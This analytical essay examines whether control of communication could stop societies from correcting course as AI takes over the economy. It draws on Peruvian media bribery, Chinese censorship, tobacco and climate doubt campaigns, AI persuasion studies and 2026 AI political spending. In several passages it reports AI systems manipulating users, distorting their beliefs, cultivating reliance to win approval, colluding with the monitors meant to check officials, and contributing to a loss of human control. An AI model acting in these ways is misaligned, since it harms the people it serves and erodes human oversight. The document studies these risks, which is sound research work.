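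Their other explanation is common knowledge. Citizens can threaten a government only if each expects many others to act. When an abuse is broadcast, everyone learns about it and also learns that everyone else has heard. Newspapers were less effective at this. Some independent papers criticised the government throughout, but Montesinos scoffed at their small print runs and did not bribe them.

Part of the difference may be that channel owners were richer than judges, so small sums would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the channels were heavily in debt.

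Bribed officials also did damage. Congress set aside the limit on presidential terms, and judges on the elections board allowed Fujimori to stand again. Montesinos also bribed a member of the congressional committee investigating his money to divert the inquiry. The captured institutions protected one another. When the owner of one channel allowed reports on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government took away his citizenship so that he could not legally own a channel, and a friendly judge gave control to other shareholders.

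The arrangement ended because of Channel N, a cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed and that had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000, an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides, and Channel N showed it over and over. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, although Montesinos had threatened their owners. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

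Peruvians had already suspected that the government was corrupt, so the tape probably did more to unite them than to inform them, as the coordination game predicts. This is only one case, though, and the bribes show what Montesinos thought television was worth, which may differ from its real influence. The tape also came out a few months after an election widely regarded as rigged, when many people were already angry.

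More importantly, Fujimori's government could not function without obedient Peruvian soldiers, officials and broadcasters, and once they expected it to fall, they had strong reason to abandon it. A production web that no longer needed human cooperation could survive the same kind of exposure.

### What censors remove and what readers never look for

Montesinos mostly wanted to keep political news off the air. Chinese censors have allowed much more criticism than one might expect. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Their software downloaded each post before the censors reached it, then checked repeatedly whether it was still there.

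Censors removed about 13 per cent of all posts. The rate varied surprisingly little with a topic's apparent political sensitivity. It was 24 per cent for topics that the researchers had rated highly sensitive and 16 to 17 per cent for the rest, which included a popular video game.

King and colleagues compared the share of posts removed during 87 sudden bursts of discussion with the share removed at other times. The share removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points during bursts about protests or other events that might bring people together. It fell by 1 point during bursts about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news. Harsh criticism of leaders did not make removal more likely.

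Some of the removed posts were not hostile to the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread in one province that the iodine in salt would protect people from radiation, and crowds rushed to buy salt. Censors deleted a large share of the posts about it. The central government supported one environmental campaigner, but censors still deleted posts supporting him on a local website, probably because he had a record of organising people.

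This pattern suggests that the censors cared most about the second step of correction. A citizen could often say that a policy was bad, but could not easily learn that thousands of others were ready to gather. If AI systems or their owners followed the same strategy, people could criticise automation widely and publicly and still be unable to organise against it. Counting critical articles would then be a poor test of whether communication was free.

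King and colleagues measured what censors removed, so their results show what the censors were trying to do, not whether it worked. Their method also missed posts that software blocked before publication, foreign sites that the government blocked, and anything people were too frightened to write. Self-censorship could well hide most of the criticism the government objects to.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment that gave some university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment involved 1,800 students, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Access alone had almost no effect, because the students who got it did not start reading politically sensitive news. When Chen and Yang temporarily encouraged some of them to read it, those students kept reading it after the encouragement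 ended.

A research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that students newly exposed to uncensored internet were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad.

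Censorship had thus reduced the students' interest in uncensored news as well as their access to it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people also need to know "where to look". Recommendation systems that rarely show news about automation could reduce people's interest in it in the same way. A temporary push was enough to revive the students' interest, however.

Chen and Yang found that the students passed on only a little of what they learned. They calculated that Chinese censorship might survive even if a large number of citizens gained uncensored access. This is discouraging for course correction, because a few well-informed people do not create common knowledge. However, students in Beijing are not typical of the population, and the experiment measured plans and opinions more than political action. Studying abroad is also something a student can do alone, and it lets them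 escape a bad government without helping to change it.

### How strongly AI systems influence people now

Most of this evidence is about people manipulating people. Evidence that AI systems can do it well is recent. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

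These results make it hard to argue that AI systems lack the ability, but they do not show how a whole society would respond. In public life, rival systems would argue back, many people would refuse to listen, and friends would discuss what they had heard. A donation is also a single decision by one person, whereas keeping a country from regulating an industry means influencing millions of people for years. But the coordination game suggests that a manipulator may not need to change many people's minds, because making them slightly less sure of one another could be enough.

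In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied AI's effects in ordinary use, rather than in contests that measure what it can do when someone wants it to persuade. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them into actions that did not fit their values.

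Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In such cases the chatbot might agree that a user was the victim of an elaborate plot. In other cases it wrote complete messages for users to send to their partners, and some users later regretted sending them. Fewer than one in a thousand could still mean up to 100,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million.

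Sharma and colleagues found two further patterns that are more worrying for the future. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, though a change in who submitted ratings could explain the rise. Users also rated these potentially harmful conversations higher than average, so a company that trained its chatbot on such ratings might make the problem worse without intending to manipulate anybody.

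The study measured potential rather than actual harm to individuals, because the researchers usually could not see what users did afterwards. Most of the risk was in personal matters such as relationships and health. A thousand people with a thousand different delusions will suffer, but they will not push an election in one direction. A slight bias shared by all conversations could, and a method that looks for serious distortions in single conversations would probably miss it. The low rate is therefore reassuring about harm to individuals, but it is little evidence of whether a society could still correct its course.

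### Being unable to act and no longer wanting to

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their three kinds of harm with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might wrongly convince her that the land is scrub, without changing what she wants. It might instead change what she wants, by leading her to care less about forests than she otherwise would. Or she might know the facts and still want to save the forest, but ask the system to write her comment to the planning authority and get one that fails to express her view.

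Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studied a form of disempowerment in which people's wants stay the same. In his model, an AI system can only give advice, which the person is always free to ignore. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. After a year, she still wants to go to the same places but can no longer find the way herself.

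The share of her behaviour that follows the advice is ε, and it changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades without encouragement, and η is how strongly the system's messages encourage it, for example by flattery. If ε starts at 0.10, with δ at 0.05 and η at 0.20, it rises to about 0.28, 0.41 and 0.50 over the next three rounds and levels off at 0.80. If the system then stopped encouraging reliance, ε would take about 14 rounds to fall by half.

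Oberman defines a person's power as what she could still guarantee for herself whatever the system said. He proves that this power never rises, and can fall, as ε increases, provided the system can recommend anything she might have done on her own. He also shows that a system rewarded for approval in each round will cultivate reliance if it looks far enough ahead, because influence now brings more influence later. In one example, such a system does best by answering questions honestly if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance if it lasts sixteen.

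A test that finds little influence on the day of release therefore fails as a safeguard, because it does not limit how much influence will develop later. An outside limit on ε restricts how much of her power the person can lose, and frequent resets of the system's memory can remove its reason to encourage reliance, but neither can undo harm already done. The model covers only one person and one adviser, and it leaves out people who listen to advice and then form a better plan of their own.

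Oberman calls the condition in his model "goals intact and hands tied". He leaves the study of changes in people's goals to future work, because researchers would first have to define and measure those changes. People whose hands are tied would still ask for change if they learned all the facts, though they would fail to get it. If their goals had changed, they could learn the same facts and not ask to correct course, even if they still had the votes and the means to stop.

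Control of communication can cause either condition, but so can other things. The production web keeps people from correcting course by making them depend on it for food and housing, without giving them any advice. Critch's successionists do not want to correct course, and they could have come to that view without an AI system persuading them. It is harder to imagine a large majority coming to welcome its own replacement without a long influence on its culture, and that influence is Sahoo's concern.

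It is also hard to tell when a change of mind is a loss of control. People often change their values after hearing good arguments, and that isn't disempowerment. Regret is one sign that something went wrong, as with the users who wished they had not sent the chatbot's messages. But people can only regret an influence after they escape it, and if it affected a whole society, there might be nobody outside it to ask.

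### When a delay is decisive

Where people still want to correct course and have the means, the damage from control of communication depends on how much time it costs them. Correction succeeds if

years to notice + years to agree + years to act < years to the point of no return

Suppose people need three years to notice a problem, two to agree that they want to change it, and three to decide on a rule and enforce it. The whole process then takes eight years, or twelve if media capture adds four.

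| Years to the point of no return | With free communication (8 years) | With media capture (12 years) | Effect of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Too late | Too late | Redundant |
| 10 | In time | Too late | Decisive |
| 20 | In time | In time | Harmless |

Capture changes the outcome only if the point of no return falls between year 8 and year 12. Nobody knows when it will come. If it were equally likely to fall at any time in the next 20 years, people would lose control in 40 per cent of cases with free communication and in 60 per cent with capture. Capture would raise the risk considerably, but two-thirds of the losses under it would also have happened with free communication.

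The four-year delay is an assumption, and the real delay could be much longer. In Peru, one small channel was enough to end the deception within weeks, but Chinese censorship, backed by a powerful state, has lasted far longer. If capture were permanent, it would decide the outcome whenever the window was longer than eight years. Capture might also bring the point of no return closer, since a reassured public has less reason to keep its old farms and skills. If that shortened the window from nine years to seven, people would lose control even if capture did not delay them at all.

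Competition can lengthen the time between agreeing to change course and doing so. A country might notice a problem and agree to act within five years, then spend another 20 trying to get its rivals to accept inspections. Free communication would still save it four years, but if it had only 20 years to correct course, it would be too late either way.

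## Whether economic power brings control of communication with it

In most versions of the Production Web, the automated companies own factories and building firms but not newspapers. A real industry that rich could buy newspapers, fund election campaigns and hire most of the lobbyists in a capital city, and looser rules might well repay the expense. If great wealth always brings control of communication, a story that includes only the wealth describes something that would not happen, even if it contains no contradiction. Even then, the control might not affect the outcome, because the wealth alone might already have been enough to produce it.

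### How the economy, culture and the state restrain one another

Kulveit and colleagues divide society into the economy, culture and the state, which people normally expect to keep one another in check. Governments ban harmful products, voters replace governments, and an industry the public despises has trouble hiring talented people. If companies began to neglect human needs, laws and public opinion should restrain them.

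However, the same connections can carry harmful influence. Suppose a haulage company has replaced its drivers and would earn more if the law let its driverless lorries into town centres. It can hire lobbyists, sponsor television programmes about road safety and buy the local news site. Once it gets the new rule, it earns more and can spend more on campaigning for the next one. Meanwhile, the former drivers have less money for their union or a newspaper subscription. Nobody has to plan this, and the AI systems driving the lorries need no political aims.

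Kulveit and colleagues use this kind of feedback to answer the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They write that "pressures on each societal system bleed into the others". People might try to protect their economic position through the state and public opinion, but companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence both. This is a better explanation of why coordination might fail than of why people wouldn't notice. The drivers know they have lost their jobs, but they then lose the means to do anything about it.

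Wealth can also influence a government without any communication from those who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that politicians may favour powerful companies just to keep their constituents prosperous. A minister whose region depends on one automated port will protect it even if its owners never call her. Economic power can therefore weaken the state's restraint on companies even when the press is free and no one lobbies.

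The argument shows that loss of influence in one system can spread to the others, but not that it must or how fast it would. A company's opponents can also use every connection that it can exploit, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate which side will usually be stronger.

### Which system fails first

Kulveit and colleagues allow the three systems to fail at different rates, but their main example starts with the economy, where companies get rich by automating and then buy influence. If this is the usual order, spending on lobbying, campaigns and media should rise after profits do, and rules should loosen after that.

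In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo argues that the loss of control starts with culture. He describes AI systems displacing people in making stories and news, in selecting what others see, and as partners in conversation. He considers the last of these the most profound, because people form and test their values by talking to each other. A distorted culture then distorts politics, which leads to weak regulation and faster adoption of AI. If he is right, people would become more willing to be replaced before companies have the power to replace them against their will.

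The theory is hard to test, because a public that does not protest might be captured or might have nothing to protest about. Sahoo's proposed index avoids asking people how they feel. It combines four scores between 0 and 1:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the share of people's attention that goes to work made by humans, and selection is the share of decisions about what to show that humans meaningfully oversee. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with other people. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human culture. The index is a weighted average of these four scores. With equal weights and scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, it is 0.6.

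A falling index would show that machines were doing more of the cultural work, but not that people's values had changed. A country whose citizens read AI-written novels and vote for strict AI laws would score badly without being captured. To test Sahoo's theory, researchers would have to check whether the index fell before resistance did. His evidence so far is mostly the claim that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The works he cites for this were published in 2014, which is too early to settle the matter.

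Three months earlier, Sahoo (2026) gave a different account in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, in which the economy, politics and culture decay together with "no overt human suppression". Information systems that compete for attention favour dramatic events, so governments devote their money and best staff to the latest crisis and lose the experts who might have prevented the next one. Officials delegate more decisions to AI because it is faster, and eventually lack the skill to challenge its recommendations. Elections continue, but the real choices happen earlier, inside systems that nobody can understand.

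His model tracks the capacity of human institutions to contest AI decisions. With D for the share of decisions delegated:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In the model, an agency that delegates half its decisions and leaves its experts idle loses 13 per cent of its capacity a year, or about half in five years. Simulated institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. But the bracketed term in the equation can never exceed 1, so capacity can never grow. The decline is therefore an assumption rather than a finding, and the model cannot represent an agency that hires and trains new experts.

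Sahoo's historical evidence is also weak. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and says the earlier figure was about 86 per cent of all federal spending. The government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion would be about 6 per cent.

| Order of events | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy first | Automated companies become rich, then spend more on influence, and rules loosen | Rich companies keep failing to get the rules they pay for, or the public accepts its replacement before they are rich |
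| Culture first | People who get their news, stories and company from AI object less to being replaced, even before jobs disappear | Opposition grows as use of AI spreads |
| All together | Public bodies lose expertise and challenge AI less often, while people's economic and cultural roles shrink at a similar pace | One system holds for decades after another has failed, or agencies rebuild their expertise after a crisis |

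The March paper describes no suppression, but communication in it is still not free. In Sahoo's account, recommendation systems determine which events officials and citizens hear about, although they optimize only for attention. He also writes that economic power funds campaigns and controls media platforms. All three accounts therefore include some control of communication. That control comes early in *Memetic Capture*, comes after the money in the example from Kulveit and colleagues, and is present throughout *Policy Myopia*.

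### Why rulers with oil allow less press freedom

Political scientists have studied a similar question about rulers whose income does not depend on their people. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) starts from the fact that every dictator needs his officials to do their jobs, but can't watch them all. Free media would expose the lazy and corrupt ones, but might also help citizens organise against him.

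A simplified version with invented numbers shows how oil affects his choice. Suppose the ruler receives R from oil. Diligent officials would bring in another 20 from the rest of the economy, and idle ones only 12. A free press keeps the officials diligent but creates a one-in-ten chance that citizens overthrow him, which would leave him with nothing. On average, he gets

with a free press: 0.9 × (R + 20)

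with a controlled press: R + 12

If R is 10, the free press is worth 27 to him and the controlled press 22, so he allows criticism. If R is 100, the free press is worth 108 and the controlled press 112, so he censors. He starts to censor once R passes 60. Better officials bring him the same extra 8 in both cases, but a ruler with more oil has more to lose in an uprising.

*Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, includes a secret service as another source of information for the ruler. The agents may collude with the officials they are supposed to watch, and preventing this is expensive. A free press is useful to the ruler partly because it is harder to corrupt.

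AI could change both sides of this calculation. Taxes on automated companies would resemble oil income, since they would not depend on how hard officials or citizens worked. AI systems that monitored officials reliably could do what the press does for the ruler without helping anyone to organise. In the example, he would then get R + 20 with a controlled press, which is more than the 0.9 × (R + 20) he would get with a free one, however little oil he has. But if the monitors colluded with the officials, like the auditors in Christiano's sensor story, the ruler would again lack reliable information about what his officials were doing.

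Egorov and colleagues tested their prediction on data that follow countries over time. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changing factors such as economic development and level of democracy. They found that media were less free in oil-rich economies, particularly in non-democratic ones. This evidence is fairly strong because it avoids much of Haber and Menaldo's objection to simple comparisons between countries. It is also compatible with their finding that oil did not make countries more authoritarian, since a government can restrict the press more without changing the form of the regime.

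Democracies may have a different weakness. Petrova (2007), in *Inequality and Media Capture*, found that media freedom tends to be lower where inequality is higher, and that this link is stronger in democracies, where the rich have reason to influence what voters believe about redistribution. If AI made a few owners very rich, this result would be more relevant to most Western countries.

Both findings support the claim that economic power tends to bring control of communication with it. But they concern human rulers and owners, who want to keep their position and fear other people. A production web no longer at risk from a revolt would have less reason to control what people said about it. Control of communication might therefore be most likely in the middle of the process, when companies can afford it and a revolt could still threaten them.

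### What the AI industry's money achieved in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 give some idea of how this works at an early stage. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, campaigned over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

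More than half of this money therefore supported candidates who favour stricter regulation. Economic power did turn into political spending, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but people with large stakes in AI paid for opposing messages. Both networks still promote AI, so voters heard its rich supporters argue about how to regulate it, but neither network paid anyone to ask whether the country should build it.

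Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed Federal Election Commission records and found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. NDTV Profit gives somewhat different figures for the race, $15 million for him and $8 million against. Bores lost although his side had more money.

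His opponents' victory also cost them future donations. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. Those employees would lose this leverage if AI systems did their work. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. According to Sledge, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

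The AI industry did badly with voters. AI super PACs made their biggest general election bet on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Estimates of the spending to support her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres.

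Opposition to AI grew over a year in which AI became more capable and more common, whereas the culture-first account predicts that opposition would shrink. Sahoo could answer that capture takes longer than a year, or that people object to data centres while their deeper values drift.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. This is weak evidence that its spending persuaded voters, because the network gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. The money also did not guarantee loyalty. After the network had spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect, he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

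Donations to safe candidates make more sense as a way to gain access. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry needs far fewer allies in Congress to block a law than to pass one, and it can block one even after losing the public argument. Lobbying works similarly and attracts less attention. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before.

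The election results cannot show what would have happened without the money, and they also reflect a national swing to the Democrats. Wealthy technology investors spent far more on broader aims than on AI regulation. Miller and colleagues put spending by Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly for Republicans, a total that probably overlaps with Leading the Future's budget. People made all these donations and chose the targets, so none of this is evidence of AI systems seeking political influence for themselves.

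### Automated comments and press releases

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and faking comments is cheap. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, produced about 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million.

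Officials could spot many of those comments because the wording repeated, but language models can word each comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for healthcare for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and people who tried to tell them apart from real ones did about as well as guessing. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

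Fake comments may not change a rule directly, since agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count supporters. The greater danger is that officials stop reading comments at all. Citizens would then lose a way of reaching their government, even if the fake comments had persuaded no one.

Companies also use AI for ordinary public relations. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 companies were using language models to help write up to 24 per cent of the text in their press releases. People still decide what a company says, but AI makes it cheaper to write, which favours those with the most to say and the money to distribute it.

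### Cause, effect and common cause

If economic power caused both captured media and loss of control, the two would occur together. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, half are so automated that companies and governments hardly need people. The table shows how many of the countries lose control.

| | Captured media | Free media |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Less automated | 1 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
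| All countries | 33 of 50 | 12 of 50 |

In this invented case, 66 per cent of countries with captured media lose control, compared with 24 per cent of those with free media. But 80 per cent of highly automated countries lose control whether or not their media are free, as do 10 per cent of the others. Here, automation causes both the capture of the media and the loss of control, and media capture has no effect on whether a country loses control.

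AI systems may gain control of communication only after people have lost control. An army that occupies a city usually takes over the radio station, often after the fighting has ended. Someone who studied only occupied cities would find the army in control of every station and might wrongly conclude that broadcasting had won the war. Similarly, automated companies could buy newspapers after people had lost the power to stop them, because the newspapers were for sale and readers could no longer afford subscriptions.

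An effect of losing control can become a reason why people don't regain it. For example, a radio station occupied after a takeover can help to prevent an uprising. In the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wealth in one year brings control of communication, which brings greater wealth in the next. Observing that wealth came first is therefore not enough to rule out control of communication as a cause. Researchers would need to find cases in which something other than wealth changed the media, such as a court ruling or a new ownership law, and see whether companies then lost political power.

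### Whether protecting communication could break the loop

How much protection would achieve depends on how much of the automated economy's growth comes from purchased influence. Suppose the automated sector is a fifth of the size of the economy that serves people. Each year, it gains 10 per cent on that economy through lower costs and another 5 per cent through favourable rules that its lobbying and publicity have won. The two are equal in size after

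ln 5 / ln 1.15 ≈ 12 years

If honest communication removed the favourable rules, the sector would take about 17 years (ln 5 / ln 1.10) to grow fivefold at 10% a year. People would have five more years, but the outcome would be the same. If all the sector's growth came from favourable rules, however, honest communication would stop that growth completely.

Well-informed voters might also demand laws that reduce the advantage from lower costs, such as a tax on automation. This could break the loop if the government could enforce the tax without losing the industry to another country. Free communication would then be essential to getting the tax passed, but the tax itself would reduce the advantage.

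In *Policy Myopia*, Sahoo proposes protecting more than communication. He wants "firewalls" between the three systems, with limits on corporate political speech, controls on the flow of capital between them, and cultural institutions that govern themselves. The speech limits and self-governing institutions would protect communication, but the capital controls would restrict money directly, which would make little sense if he thought honest information was enough.

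Someone also has to enforce the protection. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to repair another can just move the problem. A state that decides which AI-made news citizens may see gains power over how they understand the world, which the ruler in the oil model would want. Giving voters more direct power over the state, on the other hand, leaves the state more exposed to whatever influences the voters.

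Disclosure rules carry less of this risk because officials don't have to judge which messages are true. Sledge could trace the AI networks' money because the law required them to report it. But such rules don't reduce a minister's fear of losing the port, and a donor can sometimes avoid them by giving through a nonprofit.

Independent journalism also needs funding. Sahoo points out that as people lose economic power, they can fund fewer independent news outlets, universities and research groups. Readers who live on a state allowance may still subscribe to a newspaper that criticises the state or the companies that finance the allowance, but only while the allowance covers the subscription. Public funding would fill the gap but make journalists depend on the government. Over several decades, protecting communication would therefore probably require protecting people's incomes as well.

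## What happened in cases where the public was warned

People learned about the dangers of tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone-destroying gases while there was still time to act. In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies gave similar warnings about their own products. These cases help to distinguish the two mechanisms. If doubt holds people back, they should act fairly soon after most of them accept a warning, whereas competition or dependence could keep them from acting for decades after they accept it.

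The gases in the ozone case were CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

| Case | Early evidence | Who disputed it | What stood in the way | When action came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Cancer studies of 1950 | Cigarette companies, from 1954 | Addiction, profits, tobacco-growing states | US warning labels in 1966, broadcast advertising ban in 1971 |
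| Fossil fuels | Government and company research of the 1960s and 1970s | Oil and coal companies and their trade groups, mainly from the late 1980s | Dependence on the fuels, competition between countries | First treaty in 1992, but emissions were still rising in 2024 |
| Ozone layer | A 1974 paper on CFCs | CFC makers, until about 1986 | Refrigeration and foam, until substitutes arrived | US spray can ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 |
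| AI | Expert warnings over many years, then the incidents of 2026 | The US president and the head of Nvidia, among others | Rivalry between companies and with China | Voluntary pauses from July 2026, but no federal law on the most advanced AI by early December |

### Tobacco companies sold doubt

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Three years later, American researchers produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies then met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954, they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, claiming there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research.

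Doubt about whether cigarettes were harmful was enough for smokers who wanted a reason to continue, so the companies did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who named smoking as a cause of lung cancer rose from 41 per cent in 1954 to 71 per cent in 1969.

Advertising money also affected what people read. *Cigarette Advertising and Magazine Coverage of the Hazards of Smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) studied 99 American magazines over about 25 years. In a given year, magazines without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9 per cent chance of publishing an article on the risks of smoking, compared with 8.3 per cent for magazines with them. Among women's magazines, the figures were 11.7 and 5.0 per cent. Editors who already cared about health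 may have refused the advertisements, which would explain part of the difference.

In 1964, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966, but the same law stopped the states, and for some years the Federal Trade Commission, from requiring anything stronger. The tobacco industry had lost the scientific argument but still had enough supporters in Congress to weaken the response.

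American television then provided a rough test of how much communication mattered. In 1967, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to give time to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell every year until 1970. In 1971, a new law took the advertisements off the air, most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared with them, and consumption rose slightly for three years. The timing suggests that the messages had reduced smoking, although other things changed in those years too.

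The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in recent years. In 2006, a federal judge found that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

Honest information worked relatively well against tobacco because a smoker who quits removes much of her own risk, whatever other smokers do. A country that discourages smoking also does not fall behind its rivals, and may gain healthier workers. Addiction and the industry's lobbying slowed the change, but once people believed the warning, competition did not hold them back, and they did not depend on cigarettes for food or power. Of the four cases, tobacco is the clearest one in which people would probably have corrected course sooner if they had been able to communicate freely. The companies only managed to delay the correction, but it came too late for millions of smokers.

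### Fossil fuels and the limits of public acceptance

Oil companies also knew a great deal about global warming early on. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. It found that between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. In public, the company emphasised how uncertain the science was. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, drafted a plan that defined victory partly as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science.

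The campaign resembled the tobacco industry's, but behaviour did not change as much after it failed. Almost every government has accepted since the 1990s that warming is a problem, yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024.

Competition between countries explains part of this. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. A senator could vote for this resolution without doubting the science, because any country that cut its emissions would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else, as in the delegation game.

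People also depended on the fuels. When the French government planned to raise fuel taxes in 2018, drivers blocked roads across the country for weeks and the government dropped the increase. Most of the protesters were complaining about the cost of living, not disputing that climate change exists. Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and is still a major exporter of oil and gas.

Most people now say they want more action on climate change. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva et al., 2024) reports a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those surveyed, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more, 86 per cent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight it.

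Andre and colleagues also asked people how many of their compatriots would give the 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low. Suppose a country had these figures, and its people would pay only if they expected at least half of the others to pay too. Then 69 per cent would be willing in principle, but the average person would expect too few others to join and would keep her money, as in the coordination game.

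Correcting the mistake seems to help somewhat. In a separate experiment with about 8,000 Americans, Andre and colleagues told some participants how many others were trying to fight global warming or thought that people should. These participants then gave modestly more to a climate charity than those who had not heard the figures. But donating is much easier than accepting a higher fuel bill, and promising 1 per cent of one's income in an interview is easier still.

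People all over the world underestimate each other's support for climate action, so oil companies' campaigns in a few countries cannot be the only cause. People may judge others by what they see, and they see cars and holiday flights more often than private concern. If so, people could misjudge how many others want to restrain AI even if AI systems did not control communication.

Organised doubt probably still did serious harm to the climate by delaying action, because carbon dioxide accumulates and a power station built in the 1990s can run for 40 years. But doubt cannot explain why emissions kept rising in countries that accepted the science early. Emissions have fallen mainly where people found other ways to get energy at a bearable cost. Britain has more than halved its emissions since 1990, largely by replacing coal with gas and then wind, and closed its last coal-fired power station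 in 2024.

### The ozone layer and the price of a substitute

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFC makers called the theory unproven, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Switching away from CFCs was easy because pumps and other propellants already existed and were often cheaper.

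CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foam, and world production started to grow again. DuPont, the largest maker, wound down its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. DuPont supported international limits in 1986. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened the treaty, and rich countries had to stop production almost completely by 1996.

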